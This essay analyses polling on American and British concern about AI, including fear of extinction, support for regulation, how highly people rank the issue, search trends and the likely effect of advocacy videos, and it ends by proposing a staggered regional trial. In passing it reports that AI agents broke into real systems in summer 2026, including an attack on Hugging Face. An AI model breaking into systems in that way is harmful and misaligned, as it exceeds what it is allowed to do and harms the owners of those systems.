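In April 2023, shortly after the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI might end the human race, and 46 per cent said they were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov's figure that November was 43 per cent. A survey in late 2024 with nearly identical wording found 36 per cent, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. A different company may have run that survey, so the drop from 43 to 36 per cent is less certain. But the figures don't suggest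 that the warnings of 2023 produced a lasting rise in concern.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 per cent of liberals were concerned about this by September 2026, up from 42 per cent in 2023. Among conservatives the figure was almost unchanged, at 44 per cent.

These numbers don't measure how likely people think extinction is. Someone can be very concerned about extinction because it would be so terrible, while thinking it has almost no chance of happening. Three polls from autumn 2026 show how much the wording matters. Public First conducted one for Politico, which The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports another. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers the third, by ABC News, The Washington Post and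 Ipsos.

| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | They are concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival | 73% |
| Politico, 13–15 September | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| ABC, Post and Ipsos, 9–13 October | There is a high risk of human extinction from AI | 33% |

The Politico figure combines the 17 per cent who think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, the 20 per cent who see a significant risk and the 26 per cent who see a moderate one. Without the moderate group, the total is 37 per cent, close to the ABC result. Different questions could account for much of the gap between the 36 per cent in the late 2024 survey and Quinnipiac's 73 per cent in 2026, so comparing the two doesn't show that fear doubled.

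People also still think other dangers from AI are more likely than extinction. In the ABC poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems and 65 per cent that it would eliminate many jobs. Extinction ranked last of the five risks in the poll.

### Why people can agree and still not care much

Support for AI regulation was already high and has risen slightly. In October 2026, 66 per cent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up from 60 per cent in December 2025, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Only 12 per cent wanted less. Although the parties increasingly differ in their general concern about AI, 61 per cent of Republicans wanted more regulation.

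Support is lower for stricter measures. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent of Americans favoured pausing the development of more advanced models and 31 per cent wanted it to continue, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, and that most thought the United States must develop it faster than China. British opinion seems closer to what PauseAI wants. In an Opinium poll reported in LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, 37 per cent wanted to pause the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards exist, and another 18 per cent wanted to stop development altogether.

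The priority people give AI has changed much more. Navigator asks people to choose the five issues on which the president and Congress should focus. The share choosing AI rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 11 per cent in August 2026, 16 per cent in September and 21 per cent in early October. No other issue gained as much this year, and AI now ranks about level with crime and taxes. But 61 per cent chose inflation and the cost of living, 44 per cent chose jobs and the economy, and 41 per cent chose healthcare.

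Respondents can support more regulation without ranking it against other issues, but they can choose only five priorities. If 66 per cent want more regulation and only 21 per cent put AI in their top five, then at least 45 per cent of Americans want more regulation but do not rank AI that highly. A politician who opposes AI regulation may still win these voters' support by promising cheaper groceries.

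People may also doubt that voting would help. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which 64 per cent said AI was developing too quickly. In the same poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle it well, and those who preferred one party were almost evenly split between the two. In May, CBS News (2026) found that two-thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who worries about self-driving trucks, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it" (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

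Navigator's ranking may understate how much AI matters to people who fear it will take their jobs, because they could reasonably choose "jobs and the economy" instead of AI.

### What people searched for

Web searches give another rough measure of public interest. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and the Bletchley summit, all in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, then rose as suicides linked to AI, including Adam Raine's, became prominent in the news.

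The low search figure for "AI extinction" is weak evidence that people weren't interested. Search-trend tools usually scale results to the busiest point on a chart, so a term can look close to zero despite many thousands of searches. Worried people may also have typed something else, such as "will AI kill us" or the name of a film.

The result for "AI regulation" is more informative because it compares searches for the same words at different times. Famous people's warnings in 2023 did not noticeably increase those searches, but news about deaths apparently did. This supports Seismic's argument that concrete harms can make people think about policy. The preprint dates from November 2025, however, so it doesn't cover searches made after AI agents broke into real systems in summer 2026.

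### Before and after the summer of 2026

Pew's latest figures come from June, before the attack on Hugging Face in July, so they can't show its effect. Navigator asked its question about priorities both before and after the attack. The share that chose AI rose 4 points in the eight months from December to August, and then 10 points in the next two months. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from late September, also describes a rapid change.

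The attack could easily have contributed. People in the ABC poll rated hacking highest among the dangers, and safety and security was the most common worry in Navigator's October survey, ahead of the economy. But Navigator's category combines cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and threats to humanity, and neither poll gives earlier results for the same list of concerns.

The attack alone also doesn't easily explain the timing, because most of the increase came after August. The news may have spread slowly, since most people in Engagious' August focus groups had not heard of the attack. Or September's warnings may have had a larger effect. Current and former Anthropic employees said that AI could kill everyone, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Those warnings may have been more persuasive because people could now point to a real attack, in which case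 both contributed to the increase.

Contributors to a discussion at The Argument, a political magazine, compared public opinion on AI to public opinion on the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights in the United States. Polls had shown that ending it was unpopular, but how badly this would hurt Republicans became clear only once it happened. Similarly, people may have weakly favoured AI regulation for years and begun to treat it as urgent only when the danger seemed real. The midterm elections complicate this explanation, because candidates were also arguing about AI and data centres throughout this period.

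### Other reasons for concern

Fear for jobs was growing well before the summer. Pew found that 71 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. In the Quinnipiac polls, the share who expected fewer job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 per cent in a year, as Birnbaum (2026) reports in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*. Among workers, the share worried that AI could make their own job obsolete rose from 21 to 30 per cent. Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* reports that 54 per cent of British adults are worried about employment, up 13 points in a year, and that a third think AI could put their job at risk.

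CBS News found that Americans who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about its other effects. Worry about jobs may make people more pessimistic about AI in general, or people who already distrust AI may expect it to harm jobs along with everything else. Job fears explain the gradual rise in negative views better than the sudden rise in salience after August, unless many people's job prospects worsened in the same few weeks.

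The share of Americans who use AI to research topics rose from 37 to 51 per cent in the year to March 2026, while opinion of AI became more negative. But in Navigator's October survey, 26 per cent of frequent users were more anxious than hopeful, compared with 58 per cent of those who used AI rarely or never, so the two trends don't show that using AI turns people against it.

An earlier YouGov poll found the reverse for extinction. It found that 63 per cent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI might end humanity, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them. Perhaps early users were mostly people who followed the debate about AI, or perhaps seeing what the tools could do made the warnings more believable. Disappointment with AI can also turn people against it. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) found that the share of Britons who thought AI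 products had more benefits than drawbacks had fallen from 46 per cent in 2023 to 38 per cent. Ipsos suggests that AI may not be living up to the hype.

Almost a quarter of Britons told Opinium that they had stopped using AI or used it less because of warnings that it could threaten humanity. The pollster took this as a sign that warnings from industry insiders were having an effect. But people often misjudge why they do things, and they can easily accept a reason that the question suggests. A drop in actual use after the warnings would be better evidence.

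Party loyalty also seems to matter. Conservatives were about as worried about extinction in September 2026 as in 2023, but they should have become more worried too if the attack or the warnings had moved everyone equally. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and many conservatives may trust him more than they trust the heads of AI companies. Some liberals may have become more worried because a president they dislike supports the industry.

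### How much credit the videos deserve

The many successful videos that advocates released during 2025 and 2026 are unlikely to have directly caused the 14-point rise in salience. The United States has roughly 265 million adults, so a rise of that size represents about 37 million people. AI in Context's video on AI 2027 has had just over 10 million views worldwide. If every view had come from a different American adult, and one in ten of them had then made AI a priority, the national figure would have risen by about 0.4 points, which is too small a change for most polls to detect.

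The timing doesn't fit well either. The video came out in the summer of 2025, yet only 7 per cent of Americans put AI in their top five that December. The YouTubers' joint appeal to viewers to support a slowdown came on 3 October 2026, too late to explain the increase in September. Cause and effect could also be reversed, because people worried by news they have read may look for videos about AI, and feeds may then show them more.

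Results from abroad also suggest that English-language videos are not the main cause of fear. Politico's pollster asked the same question in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. According to a Ukrainian-language report, 55 to 65 per cent of respondents in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. French, German and Spanish people probably saw far fewer of these videos than Americans did, but their answers were similar.

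Advocacy may still have had an indirect effect. A video can influence a journalist, a politician or an employee of an AI company, who then reaches far more people than the video did. Advocates also spent years training people who went on to work at AI companies, and some of September's warnings came from people inside Anthropic. Those warnings might not have existed without earlier advocacy, but a video's view count doesn't include people who heard them on television. National polls and persuasion experiments that test a single message can't reveal this kind of influence either.

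### A study that could separate the causes

A group could learn much more by starting a campaign in different regions at different times. It might divide a country into 40 regions, draw lots to decide the order, and launch the same advertisements in ten new regions each month. Pollsters would question people in all 40 regions before the campaign and after each stage. A new attack or a famous resignation would affect regions with and without the advertisements, so the difference between them would show what the campaign added. With invented numbers, the result after the first month might look like this:

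| | Put AI in top five before | Put AI in top five after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions with advertisements | 16% | 23% | +7 points |
| Regions still waiting | 16% | 21% | +5 points |

The campaign would account for 2 points of the 7-point rise in the regions that received it. Polling only those regions would have made it look more than three times as effective as it was.

For a trial like this to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 2-point difference, pollsters would need roughly 6,000 respondents in each group. For comparison, the ABC poll questioned 2,545. They would need more because people in the same region tend to be similar, but fewer if they questioned the same people each time. Pollsters should also ask separately about general concern, extinction, regulation and priorities, because the polls show that one can change without the others. If some regions saw advertisements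 about extinction and others saw ones about jobs, the trial could also test Seismic's strategy outside a survey.

A trial that starts a campaign in some regions later than others would work better for advertisements than for creators. A campaign can buy advertisements in one city, but it can't ask YouTube to show an episode of SciShow only in Ohio. People also share videos with friends in regions where the campaign isn't supposed to have started, which would make its effect look smaller than it is. The trial also wouldn't show whether a rise in concern across all regions came from an attack, a warning or fear for jobs. To study that, pollsters could question a few hundred people every day and, when a company unexpectedly disclosed an incident, compare answers from just before and just after the news.

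No AI safety group seems to have published a staggered regional trial. Extinction Rebellion's Facebook experiment shows that a protest group can take part in a large field trial, but it compared wordings of an invitation and did not track public opinion. Campaigners who think catastrophe is close may dislike making some regions wait, but most of them can't afford to advertise everywhere at once. Some regions would have to wait anyway, so choosing them by lot would have little downside.
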